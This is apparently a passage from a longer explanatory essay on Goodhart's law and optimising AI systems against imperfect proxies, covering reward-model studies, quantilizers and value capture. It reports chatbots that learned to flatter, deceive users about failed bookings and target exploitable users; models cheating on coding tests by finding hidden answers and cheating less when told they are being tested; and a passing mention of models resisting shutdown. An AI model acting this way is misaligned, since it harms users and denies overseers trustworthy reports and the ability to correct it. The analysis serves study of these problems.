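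They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. If the original model's gold score is 0, these curves fit the results well:

- For best-of-n sampling, R = d(α − βd).
- For reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d).

R is the gold score. For best-of-n sampling, α is how steeply it climbs at the start, and β is how quickly the climb turns into a fall. Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gold score peaks at 1 when d is 2 and returns to 0 when d is 4. Because d grows very slowly with the number of drafts, the peak comes at about 148 drafts and the return to 0 at about 24 million. If a better reward model halved β, the gold score would keep rising until about 24 million drafts and peak at 2.

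Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it still held when they tested it with up to 60,000. This qualifies Maier and colleagues' claim that nobody can find the breaking point in advance. A developer can sometimes predict how the curve will continue, but only after measuring the better score for long enough to fit a formula.

Larger reward models and those trained on more comparisons were more robust to optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a reward model did little better than guessing, whatever its size. Making the language model larger had less effect. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. The researchers tried only these two sizes, so this is weak evidence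 about much larger models.

Gao and colleagues think the gold score fell mainly because of extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model might learn to score longer answers higher at any length, and the language model would then write far too much. Simple noise in the proxy doesn't explain the fall, because independent bell-curve errors would only have slowed the gold score's rise. The researchers didn't expect their GPT-3-series models to be capable of manipulating the reward model on purpose, and they warned that the curves might not hold for systems that could.

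*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that in 2024 Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they trained language models directly on people's preferences, without a reward model. It also notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no formula for its effect. A developer therefore can't use Gao and colleagues' curves to work out how much optimisation a given set of preference data can support.

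### Proxies that correlate with the goal

Gao and colleagues built their proxies to imitate the gold model. Designers more often pick a proxy that seems to correlate with what they want. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues tested five proxies that correlated with the true reward as long as the system behaved ordinarily. Three came from simulators of motorway traffic, an epidemic and a diabetic patient's blood sugar. A fourth came from a toy world in which a robot waters tomatoes. The fifth was a small reward model for a chatbot, with a larger reward model as the true reward.

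In the traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward depends on total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Among human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But when the researchers trained the self-driving cars to raise average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps. Traffic already on the motorway sped up, while the drivers stuck on the ramps waited indefinitely.

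The table gives the true reward for each task. Higher is better, and the scales differ between rows.

| Task | Proxy | Ordinary behaviour | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained on the proxy with the best penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | Average speed | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | Leaves out political costs | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
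| Blood sugar (thousands) | Puts the cost of insulin first | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | Small reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Tomatoes | Adds a reward for standing in a sprinkler | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

When the researchers trained systems on any of the five proxies alone, the result was worse than ordinary behaviour. In the traffic simulator, the true score was about 25 times as bad. A correlation observed before training did not prevent this, because training led the systems into situations that were rare or absent when the designers chose the proxy.

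The penalties discouraged the systems from straying too far from ordinary behaviour, and the best ones made all five proxies useful. Their effect depended heavily on what they measured. Developers of chatbots usually penalise changes in what a system does in each situation. In the blood-sugar simulator, giving slightly less insulin each time is a small change of this kind, but over many doses it takes the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The best penalty on changes in action scored −73.4, slightly worse than ordinary behaviour. A penalty that also covered changes in the situations the system reached scored −47.6.

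Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a lower limit on how much true reward improves. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under ordinary behaviour, and let g be the gain in the proxy, in standard deviations. Let χ² measure how much the situations and actions differ from ordinary ones. The gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is then at least

(g − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

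Suppose r is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by 0.8 standard deviations. If χ² is 1, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.25 standard deviations. If the system strays further for the same gain, so that χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.5, and the true reward may have fallen.

But a designer who can't observe the true reward has to estimate r. The researchers also used the true reward to find the best strength for each penalty, so their results show what a well-chosen penalty can do, but not how well a designer would choose one.

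In the tomato world, training on a penalised proxy even gave better results than training on the true reward. This is possible because training doesn't reliably find the behaviour that earns the most reward. Maier and colleagues point out that in machine learning generally, models, data and computing time are limited, so a trained system almost never fully meets even the objective it was given. A poor result can therefore come from imperfect training as well as from a bad proxy. In these experiments the proxy is the more likely cause, because the systems did so much worse than the ordinary behaviour they were meant to improve on.

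### Training on thumbs up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied something much closer to the company's plan. They trained a chatbot on feedback from its users, a thumbs up or a thumbs down, though other language models played the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. After each round of conversations they trained it on the best- and worst-rated ones, and they repeated this until ratings stopped rising. Another language model judged how harmful the replies were. There were four kinds of conversation:

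- Users talked about a temptation, such as taking drugs, and rated the chatbot highly if it encouraged them.
- Users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed where they couldn't see it.
- Users wondered whether to try something harmful for the first time, and rated the conversation after acting on the advice.
- Users asked political questions that gave away their own views.

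Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and ratings rose as this happened. The chatbot encouraged drug use, told users that failed bookings had gone through, left out the drawbacks of harmful choices, and agreed with extreme political views.

Not everyone rewards bad advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the drug-use conversations with users, only 2% of whom gave high ratings to harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise this 2% from their background information and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the background information didn't describe the 2% as gullible.

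Standard tests mostly missed the problem. On public benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language, the trained chatbots often scored about the same as before. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the difference disappeared. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. Filtering out conversations that another model flagged as harmful stopped the false claims about bookings, but the chatbot then began to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

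Asking the chatbot to explain itself wouldn't have helped much either. When it wrote out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user's well-being. Williams and colleagues caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed them to be exploitable. They admit that their set-up for users trying something harmful was unrealistic, but reply that only a small minority of real users need to be like this. That reply is partly fair. The experiment is good evidence of what training does with exploitable feedback, but it doesn't show how much of real users' feedback is exploitable.

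### When models cheat on tests

Developers also train models on tasks that software can grade, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, this training has brought large gains in reasoning but can also reward models for exploiting loopholes, such as finding a hidden answer key. The grade is a proxy for the ability to do the work, which is what the developer wants.

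In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much that METR couldn't reliably measure its abilities (METR, 2026). METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. It estimates this by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

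METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment, or by using methods that the task disallows. In some cases Sol gained access to information about hidden tests or to the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated in the same way. The estimated time horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts:

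| How METR scores cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in every row. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models.

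Each rule for scoring cheating has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, because a model that took a shortcut might have succeeded without it. Counting it as success credits the model with working out an answer that it only found. Excluding the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that METR most needed.

To settle which rule is right, someone has to decide what counts as a legitimate way to do a task, and no further measurement of Sol's behaviour would decide that. A programmer who uses a standard library to sort a list isn't cheating, but one who copies the expected output is, even if both programs pass the tests. The difference depends on what the person who set the task could reasonably expect. That is a normative judgement, though people who know the task's purpose will usually agree about it.

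Evaluators have also tried to measure cheating directly, and their figures for one model vary widely. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, a test from the Center for AI Safety, IT Brew reports. Its rate was 4.1% on a tracker run by the security company Gray Swan, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an unfinished benchmark on which its rate was about 30%. Each rate applies to a particular set of temptations, so none is the model's overall rate of cheating. The rankings are more consistent. Opus 5.5 was among the models least likely to cheat on all three tests, and Gemini and Grok models had high rates on both CheatBench and Gray Swan's tracker.

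A low cheating rate can also be misleading. peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat, and it took a shortcut in 34% of attempts. When the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line only lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used a single task. If the effect is real, a model could score well on tests of honesty by behaving better when it can tell it is being tested.

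METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If a later model showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection.

### The better standard is also a measure

In the controlled studies, researchers detected divergence by comparing the proxy with another measure. Gao and colleagues used a larger reward model, and Williams and colleagues relied largely on a language model's judgements of harm. Laidlaw and colleagues also used a larger reward model for their chatbot, but in their other experiments they used rewards that designers had written for simulators. They didn't train a chatbot on the larger model because they had found that a chatbot could exploit it too, given enough optimisation. What they called the true reward could have been the proxy in another experiment.

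The experiments therefore show that two measures diverged. To conclude that training made things worse, we also need an argument that the better measure is close enough to what matters. This is easy for the traffic simulator, where the better measure is commuting time, because being stuck on an on-ramp indefinitely is bad for drivers on any sensible view. It is harder for the gold reward model, because a low score from a neural network isn't bad in itself. We would need to show that the answers with lower scores were in fact worse.

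Gao and colleagues studied the gap between a reward model and the labels it learns from, and say that their experiment doesn't capture the gap between those labels and what people intend. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The raters had labelled what they saw, so a reward model that matched their labels perfectly would still have rewarded the hand for appearing to grasp the ball.

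If a small reward model's mistakes do harm under optimisation, mistakes in people's labels plausibly will too, though the two kinds of mistake needn't behave alike. Collecting more comparisons brought the small reward models closer to the gold model, but it wouldn't correct a labelling mistake that all the raters share.

Two curves also can't show which measure has gone wrong. In the laboratory, the researchers settle this by naming one measure the true reward. If the company's ratings rose while scores from its long interviews fell, the interviews might be at fault, perhaps because a new interviewer was less friendly. The company would have to look at the conversations to decide which measure had gone wrong.

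### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI faced such a decision in April 2025, after it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresh data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

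Most of the tests before release looked good. OpenAI ran its usual sets of questions and gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. None of the tests it used to decide on releases specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signs from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

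OpenAI finished the release on a Friday. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts users' complaints that the model had become fawning. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

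OpenAI's account is weaker evidence about causes than the experiments are. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and said only that each change may have contributed. It didn't report results for a version with every change except the new reward from user feedback. Williams and colleagues could show that feedback was responsible because it was what they trained on.

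The case is stronger evidence that the result was bad. OpenAI withdrew the update because people looked at what the model was telling users and decided, on reflection, that an assistant shouldn't behave like that, not because a better metric had fallen. OpenAI described replies that validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and it connected them with risks to mental health. These would be reasons to call the replies bad even if every user had tapped thumbs up.

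People can be wrong about this too. Those who complained in public may not have been typical users, and OpenAI had its reputation to consider. But on any of the main theories of welfare, encouraging someone to act on a passing rage will usually make their life worse, so OpenAI's reasons don't depend on which theory is right.

### Running the experiment on the assistant

The one-week rating gives flattery more time to wear off than a thumbs up does, but the company would still need to check for divergence. It could save ten copies of the assistant during training and give each the same 500 messages about rashes that a doctor considers worrying. If the average rating rose from each copy to the next while fewer replies told the user to see a doctor, the company would have found a divergence, and hardly anyone would dispute that the advice had become worse despite the higher ratings.

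The total could hide the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found. Suppose ten of the 500 messages come from users who plainly hope to hear that it's nothing. The first copy sends 450 users to a doctor, including nine of those ten. The last copy reassures all ten and treats everyone else as before, so the total falls only to 441. The company might well attribute that drop to chance. To notice the problem, it would have to write many more messages from users who want reassurance and count those results separately.

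There is no such count for the man who wanted to write to his brother. The company could have people read the advice each copy gives him, say which they think serves him best, and explain why. If a reader thought the highest-rated copy's advice was slightly off, the company would need to find out what she had noticed before dismissing her objection.

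## Choosing how to use an imperfect measure

Suppose the company tests its saved copies of the assistant on the 500 messages about rashes. From copy to copy, the average rating keeps rising, while the number of users they send to a doctor rises at first and then falls. The company still wants to use the ratings, because they carry some information about benefit and are the only measure it has from every user. It could optimise for them less, combine them with other measures, or hand some decisions back to people. These options differ mainly in how much the company must know about the target to use them.

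### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to train until users start to do worse and then stop. Neth calls this "chill optimization" and points out that it requires fairly little. The company only has to tell whether its users are doing better or worse than before. It doesn't have to know how much better off they are, or measure everything that matters to them. When they start to do worse, it stops training, looks for a better proxy and tries again.

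In training, the company can also return to an earlier copy. Suppose four successive copies send 430, 452, 449 and 431 of 500 users to a doctor. The drop from 452 to 449 could easily be chance, because at a rate of about 90% the count may vary by six or seven from one run to the next. The drop to 431 is harder to dismiss as chance, so the company restores the copy that scored 452. A school system can't undo the effects of a year of teaching to the test in the same way.

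Early stopping fails if the harm arrives late. If the assistant recommends investments that collapse after a year, the company will have trained for another year before it finds out. Neth adds that people also need to know *why* things are getting worse. If users were losing their savings because of a recession, and the assistant's advice was reducing their losses, the company would be wrong to stop. Someone also has to be willing and able to stop. Institutions may have legal reasons to keep using a failing proxy, and a capable AI system might prevent people from switching it off. Neth mentions some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

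Even if early stopping works, it may gain nothing. If users do worse from the first step of training, the best copy is the one the company had before training began.

### Quantilizers

Another way to limit optimisation is to make the system less selective. Jessica Taylor proposed such an agent, called a quantilizer, as an alternative to agents that maximise. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, gives the example of a maximiser told to win money on the stock market, which would do so regardless of whether it caused a crash.

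Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a precise definition, which works roughly like this:

1. Start with ordinary behaviour, such as what people do when they demonstrate the task. Let D(a) be the probability of action a.
2. Rank the actions by their proxy scores.
3. Keep the top fraction q.
4. Choose among those at random, in proportion to how often each one ordinarily occurs.

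If q is 1, the agent imitates ordinary behaviour. As q shrinks towards 0, the agent comes closer to choosing the highest-scoring thing people ever do.

This gives a limit on expected harm, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Under ordinary behaviour, the actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q. The quantilizer takes only these actions, so it has to scale their probabilities up to a total of 1 by multiplying each by 1/q. It therefore takes any action with a probability Q(a) of at most D(a)/q. Let h(a) be the harm that action a does, which is never less than 0. Then

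expected harm = Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ Σ D(a)h(a)/q = (1/q) × (expected harm of ordinary behaviour).

If the expected harm of ordinary behaviour is 0.001 and q is 0.01, the expected harm of the quantilizer is at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. For example, suppose one ordinary reply in 1,000 causes a disaster, counted as a harm of 1. In the worst case, all of these replies score in the top 1%, where they make up a tenth of the replies. If the disasters are unrelated to the score, the expected harm stays at 0.001.

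The earlier example of exploits is close to the worst case. One reply in 100 was an exploit, which scored ten points too high and was really worth about −5. To build a quantilizer, the company could write 1,000 drafts, keep the top fraction by score, and send one of those at random:

| Fraction kept (q) | Share of sent replies that are exploits | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | −0.05 |
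| 50% | 2% | 0.7 |
| 10% | 10% | 1.1 |
| 5% | 20% | 0.7 |
| 2% | 50% | −1.2 |
| 1% | 100% | −5.0 |

Keeping the top 10% gives a slightly better result than sending the highest-scoring of a few drafts, which gave at best 0.93, with 8 drafts. But the average score rises all the way down the table, so a company that saw only scores would want to make q smaller. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the danger that adjusting the setting seems to improve performance while it raises the risk, until the agent fails, possibly suddenly.

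The bound is also only as good as the estimate of ordinary harm, and *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution of actions would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected error. The company must not let good effects cancel bad ones in that estimate. Suppose one ordinary reply in 100 is a blunt warning that does 100 points of good, another one in 100 is false reassurance that does 100 points of harm, and the rating misses both effects. The missed effects average zero, so ordinary replies look safe. But users dislike blunt warnings and like reassurance, so the top 10% of replies by rating contains all of the false reassurance and none of the warnings, and the missed effects in that group average −10 points per reply.

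Carey proves a general result of this kind. If the part of the true reward that the proxy misses has an upper limit, some quantilizer gives the best guaranteed performance. If that part has no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee, because large unmeasured benefits in ordinary behaviour may be offsetting large harms. If it has a lower limit but no upper one, either imitation or full optimisation has the best guarantee. For instance, if the proxy can miss at most one point of harm and full optimisation gains five, the agent may as well optimise.

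Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, using recordings of people playing. In one, the true reward was for a robot to stay up and move forwards, but the proxy was how far it leaned forwards. An agent trained on the proxy leaned and fell over. Quantilizers did better than agents trained on the proxy in all three tasks, but they didn't clearly do better than imitating people. The quantilizer with a q of 0.01 did much better than imitation in the leaning task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. The guarantee applies to an ideal quantilizer, but a real one has to learn from a sample, and the top 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is fewer than four.

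The bound also grows quickly if an agent makes many choices. If the assistant picks each of six messages in a conversation from its top 10%, a harmful conversation could become up to a million times as likely as usual. The company can avoid this by ranking whole conversations instead. *Embedded Agency* also points out that a quantilizer that builds or modifies other agents has no special reason to make them quantilizers too.

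### Changing or combining proxies

The company could change the proxy as it goes instead of limiting how hard it pursues one proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that full optimisation drives omitted features to their lowest levels, and they proposed this method to prevent it. Neth explains the method in terms of sensitivity, which is how much true value changes when a small amount of resources goes into a feature. At each moment, the proxy contains only the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and everything else stays fixed. The optimiser then moves resources from where they matter least to where they matter most.

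In their example, a website starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. Adding a unit of a feature takes more resources the more of it there already is, so sensitivity is high for revenue and low for diversity. If the site trades diversity for revenue and leaves the other two features alone, both reach 5. It can then trade well-being for engagement in the same way, which brings all four features to 5 and gives the highest possible total.

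Neth objects that this requires people to measure every feature, since any of them might be needed next, and to measure the true value to calculate the sensitivities. They also have to hold the remaining features constant, which is difficult if they can't measure those features. People use proxies because they can't do these things.

Another method is to require the system to do well on several proxies at once. The company could train five reward models and score each reply by the lowest of the five predictions. If each model overrates one reply in 100, and their mistakes are independent, all five will overrate the same reply only once in ten billion. But if they all learned from the same users, who like reassurance about rashes, the five may overrate the same replies and be no better than a single model.

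Neth again objects that a set of proxies can all fail to measure the same thing. This is less of a problem for ensembles than for the sensitivity method, because an ensemble doesn't need to measure the true value if its members make different mistakes. But it can only correct mistakes that at least one member avoids. Adding a doctor's judgement to the ratings would help with rashes far more than adding four more models of the ratings.

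People can also change a proxy after it fails. Neth defends critics of AI who "move the goalposts" when a system passes a test of intelligence. If a system can pass without being intelligent in the sense the critics cared about, they have learned something about the test and may reasonably replace it. But they need some independent idea of intelligence to judge that the test has failed.

### A system that knows the proxy is wrong

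A designer could also tell the system that its proxy is only a proxy. The forum post *All I know is Goodhart* shows that this makes no difference if the proxy's error is as likely to be an underestimate as an overestimate.

Suppose an agent can do nothing, which is worth 0, or carry out plan A, which scores 10, or plan B, which scores 9. It believes that each plan's true value is equally likely to be 20 points above or 20 points below its score. These errors cancel on average, so the agent expects each plan to be worth its score and chooses A. If it then learns that the highest-scoring plan is worse than doing nothing, it can infer that A is worth −10, and it drops A.

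But the agent now chooses B, whose possible errors still cancel. A reader of the post objected in a comment that unless the agent knows how the errors of different plans are related, it will just find another plan with a high score and the same kind of fault. Another reader pointed out that the agent can't tell when to stop just from knowing that its proxy leaves something out. It should keep going if spare resources are plentiful or the missing feature matters less than the included one.

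So the system needs more information, which it could get by asking. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues described cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game for a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot does well by learning what the person wants, so it has a reason to watch, ask questions and accept correction.

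Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that the man wants to make peace with his brother. Writing a warm letter is worth 10 if he does and −10 if he doesn't, while leaving the matter alone is worth 0. Writing without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If asking takes time and patience worth 1, asking first is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 on average, so the assistant should ask.

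This assumes he answers correctly. If his answer is right only 70% of the time, asking is worth 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2, the same as writing without asking. An assistant that treated his answer as certain would overestimate the benefit of asking.

One comment on the post states the objection in general terms. If a machine asks someone called Gordon how beautiful a painting is, it learns only what he reports, which is another measure of how beautiful he finds it. Repeated questions may also change his answer, and a system that chooses its own questions could exploit his biases. Neth makes a related point about systems meant to learn our preferences. Under the usual assumptions of decision theory, learning someone's preferences amounts to learning their utility function, so it seems no easier than constructing a proxy.

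A new measure can still be worth having. The assistant learns something about the man's wishes from his answer that it wouldn't learn from a year of average ratings. Asking works badly when people don't know the answer. The woman with the rash knew that she wanted to be healthy but not that the rash was dangerous, so the assistant would need to ask a doctor.

### Writing the target in evaluative words

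Ruth Chang thinks that non-evaluative proxies are bound to fail, and she wants designers to build systems that process evaluative facts directly. According to Cheng, she thinks such systems would have to be "small AI", each specialised in a kind of normative problem rather than a practical task. One system might learn how to break bad news, whether about a rash or a job, and another might learn how to share scarce things fairly.

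Developers already state some of their aims in evaluative words. They write constitutions, lists of principles such as "be helpful", and have a language model apply them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects that such lists don't define the words or specify how they are related. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a system told to be helpful might supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. If developers add "but be safe" after an accident, the system may start refusing to give any medical advice. Members of the public who help write principles also contribute slogans, or sentences like "The AI should be fun", which are hard to apply.

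Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which limit what can count as a value and record the reasons behind it. In one method they describe, an interviewer presents a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interviewer asks what people would consider in choosing a reply, such as whether it was kind or supportive, because people on both sides of a political dispute might agree on that. If asked which outcome they preferred or which principle they supported, many would just give their side in the dispute. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few existing systems.

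A sceptic can object that training still runs on descriptive labels, even if the developer's document says "be kind". A rater may think hard about whether a reply is kind, but the computer receives only a record that she ticked "kind". If a language model applies a constitution instead, the computer receives a record of which reply the model chose. Training makes the system more likely to give replies that get these records, even when the records are mistaken.

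This seems right about the mechanics of training, and it means that using evaluative words doesn't avoid Goodhart's law. Those words can still produce a better indicator. If the company asked a doctor whether the assistant had told the woman what she needed to know, instead of asking whether she was satisfied, it would get a different tick. Language models also learn a good deal about how people use words like "honest" before anyone trains them on ratings, so a developer may be able to refer to a concept the model already has instead of building it up from ticks. However, the model may not act on that concept.

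### Hard choices

Some choices may have no best option that a measure could identify. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (February 2026), Chang gives the example of someone choosing between becoming a commercial lawyer and becoming a philosopher. She thinks neither career need be better than the other, and they needn't be equally good either. She calls such options "on a par".

Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses the *small improvement test* to show that such options aren't equal. Suppose someone has no preference between two careers, one of them in law. If the careers were equally good, a slightly higher salary in law would make law better. But the person may still have no preference after hearing about the higher salary, so the careers weren't equal.

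An agent that gives each option a number can't represent this. If both careers score 7, the better-paid version of law scores a little more than 7 and so beats philosophy. If the careers have different scores, one of them was already better. Designers also can't identify hard choices by listing the Pareto optimal options, which they sometimes do to avoid adding everything up. An option is Pareto optimal if no other option is better in one way without being worse in another. Wang gives the example of preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Each option offers something that the other doesn't, so both go on the list, but nobody would find the choice hard.

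Chang proposes that AI systems recognise hard choices and present them to people. She holds that a person can then commit to an option, and so give themselves new reasons for it, or drift into one without committing. A machine might predict which career someone would commit to, but it can't make the commitment for them. When her interviewer suggested that letting a machine choose between options on a par would do little harm, Chang compared it to letting well-meaning parents choose your career and spouse. Even if each choice were fine, you would be living the life your parents chose for you.

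Wang agrees that current AI agents fail to identify hard choices, but criticises Chang for not explaining precisely what goes wrong when they fail, especially as nobody expected earlier computer programs to identify them. Wang also argues that keeping a person involved won't be enough in many settings. A self-driving car can't stop to ask its passenger how to share a risk between a cyclist and a pedestrian, but its engineers can consider the question in advance. In a study of liver transplants that Wang describes, researchers simulated hundreds of rules for offering organs, discarded any that were worse than another in some way and better in none, and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

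Some philosophers doubt that any options are on a par, and think hard choices are hard only because we don't know which option is better. Even if they are right, designers have a reason to leave some decisions to people. If nobody knows whether the man should write to his brother, he has a better claim to decide than the company does. Leaving decisions to people fails if the system consults them about so many trivial things that they tire of it, or if it describes one option so warmly that it has in effect chosen for them.

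### Values that steer the search

In the approaches so far, the system searches for whatever scores best, and designers try to improve the scoring or limit the search. Turner replies that an agent's values can guide its search instead of being what it maximises, as his comparison of two children illustrated. A boy who cares about learning physics thinks of a few things he could do that evening, and his interest affects which ones occur to him and which he picks. He doesn't look through every possible plan for the one that makes him feel most studious.

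Turner argues that such an agent also has a reason to avoid being fooled. If the boy realised that a plan would only trick him into thinking he was learning, he wouldn't want to carry it out, because he wouldn't learn anything. Turner also describes a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he flies into rages. If he knows this about himself, he can stay away from the house. His values are imperfect, but they include a wish to avoid situations where they fail.

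Turner also uses his brother as an example. He doubts that his brother's concern for him matches his own values perfectly, yet he expects that a future his brother controlled would still contain a lot that he values. He shouldn't expect this if optimisation made every imperfection disastrous.

Turner's reply is a good answer to the assumption that every agent must search for the highest score on some internal test. It is less help to a company that trains on ratings, because training itself searches for behaviour that gets high ratings. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to encourage drug use in the users who would reward it, and it may have done so without ever looking for ways to fool anyone. The company would need a training method that reliably produced an agent like the child who cares about the work, rather than the one who cares about his mother's judgement. The reply also requires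 the agent to have the right value, and Turner accepts that a superintelligent agent that cared about paperclips and not about people would be fatal.

### Do a system's motives have to be exactly right?

In a 2025 essay written shortly before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith argues that AI systems can be safe even if their motives are strange or slightly wrong. He is responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They expect current methods to produce systems with a tangle of alien drives, and they expect those drives to lead to catastrophe once the systems are powerful enough.

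Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that optimising the whole future for slightly wrong values would be disastrous, but he doesn't want anyone to build a system to do that. He wants systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and he thinks they can do this with motives that apply to actions rather than long-term outcomes. For example, someone who won't lie doesn't usually try to minimise the number of lies in the world or find the most honest action possible. They rule out lying and then choose among the remaining options for other reasons.

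Carlsmith compares this to recognising cats. A program can identify nearly all ordinary photographs of cats even if its concept of a cat is odd. But a search for the image it rates as most cat-like might find something no person would call a cat. Similarly, a system might be guided by "schmonesty", which agrees with honesty throughout training but differs from it in some strange cases. If the system uses schmonesty only to rule out actions, it may behave honestly in every situation it actually meets. We also trust many people even though their ideas of honesty differ a little.

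But the rest of the system may be searching for a way past the filter. Suppose the filter wrongly passes one harmful plan in 10,000. An agent that considers ten harmful plans in the course of its work has about a 0.1% chance of finding one that gets through. An agent that searches a million harmful plans because they would help it reach a goal will find about 100. Carlsmith discusses this as the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. For example, an agent that is forbidden to lie may find a way to do the same damage without quite lying.

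He also thinks the weight of such motives has to be about right. If it is too low, a large enough gain will outweigh them. If a ban on false reassurance had unlimited weight, the assistant might send every user with a mosquito bite to hospital. He therefore wants developers to restrict what a system is *able* to do as well as what it is motivated to do, so that its motives have fewer harmful options to rule out.

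Carlsmith takes some comfort from how well the AI systems of the time behaved in new situations. METR's later results for GPT-5.6 Sol should reduce that comfort a little, because a model that often breaks the rules of a test isn't reliably following instructions. The results don't show that the model had alien long-term goals. Carlsmith still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on the strange motives of systems smarter than people, and he wants any period in which we have to do so to be short.

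### When the number replaces the value in people's minds

Most of these options depend on people noticing when a proxy fails, but people may stop noticing. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes one way this happens, which he calls *value capture*. Someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simple version of them, usually a number, and comes to reason with the simple version instead. For example, a woman might buy a step counter to improve her health, then pace her kitchen at midnight to reach 10,000 steps when sleep would be better for her.

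Neth attributes the harm of value capture to the failure of proxies. If the woman maximises steps, she will eventually sacrifice parts of her health that the counter doesn't record. Nguyen has a further worry, which applies even to quite a good measure. People who adopt a ready-made measure no longer work out for themselves what they care about, or adjust it to their own lives. His book *The Score* (2026) compares such measures with the points in games. Players stop caring about points when the game ends, but an employee can't easily stop caring about a number that her promotion depends on.

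The change can also happen in stages, with no one person making the whole mistake. Edelman and colleagues describe how a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement figure for the recommendation system, a count of daily users for the company, and then quarterly revenue for the market. Each group may be sensibly pursuing the number it was given.

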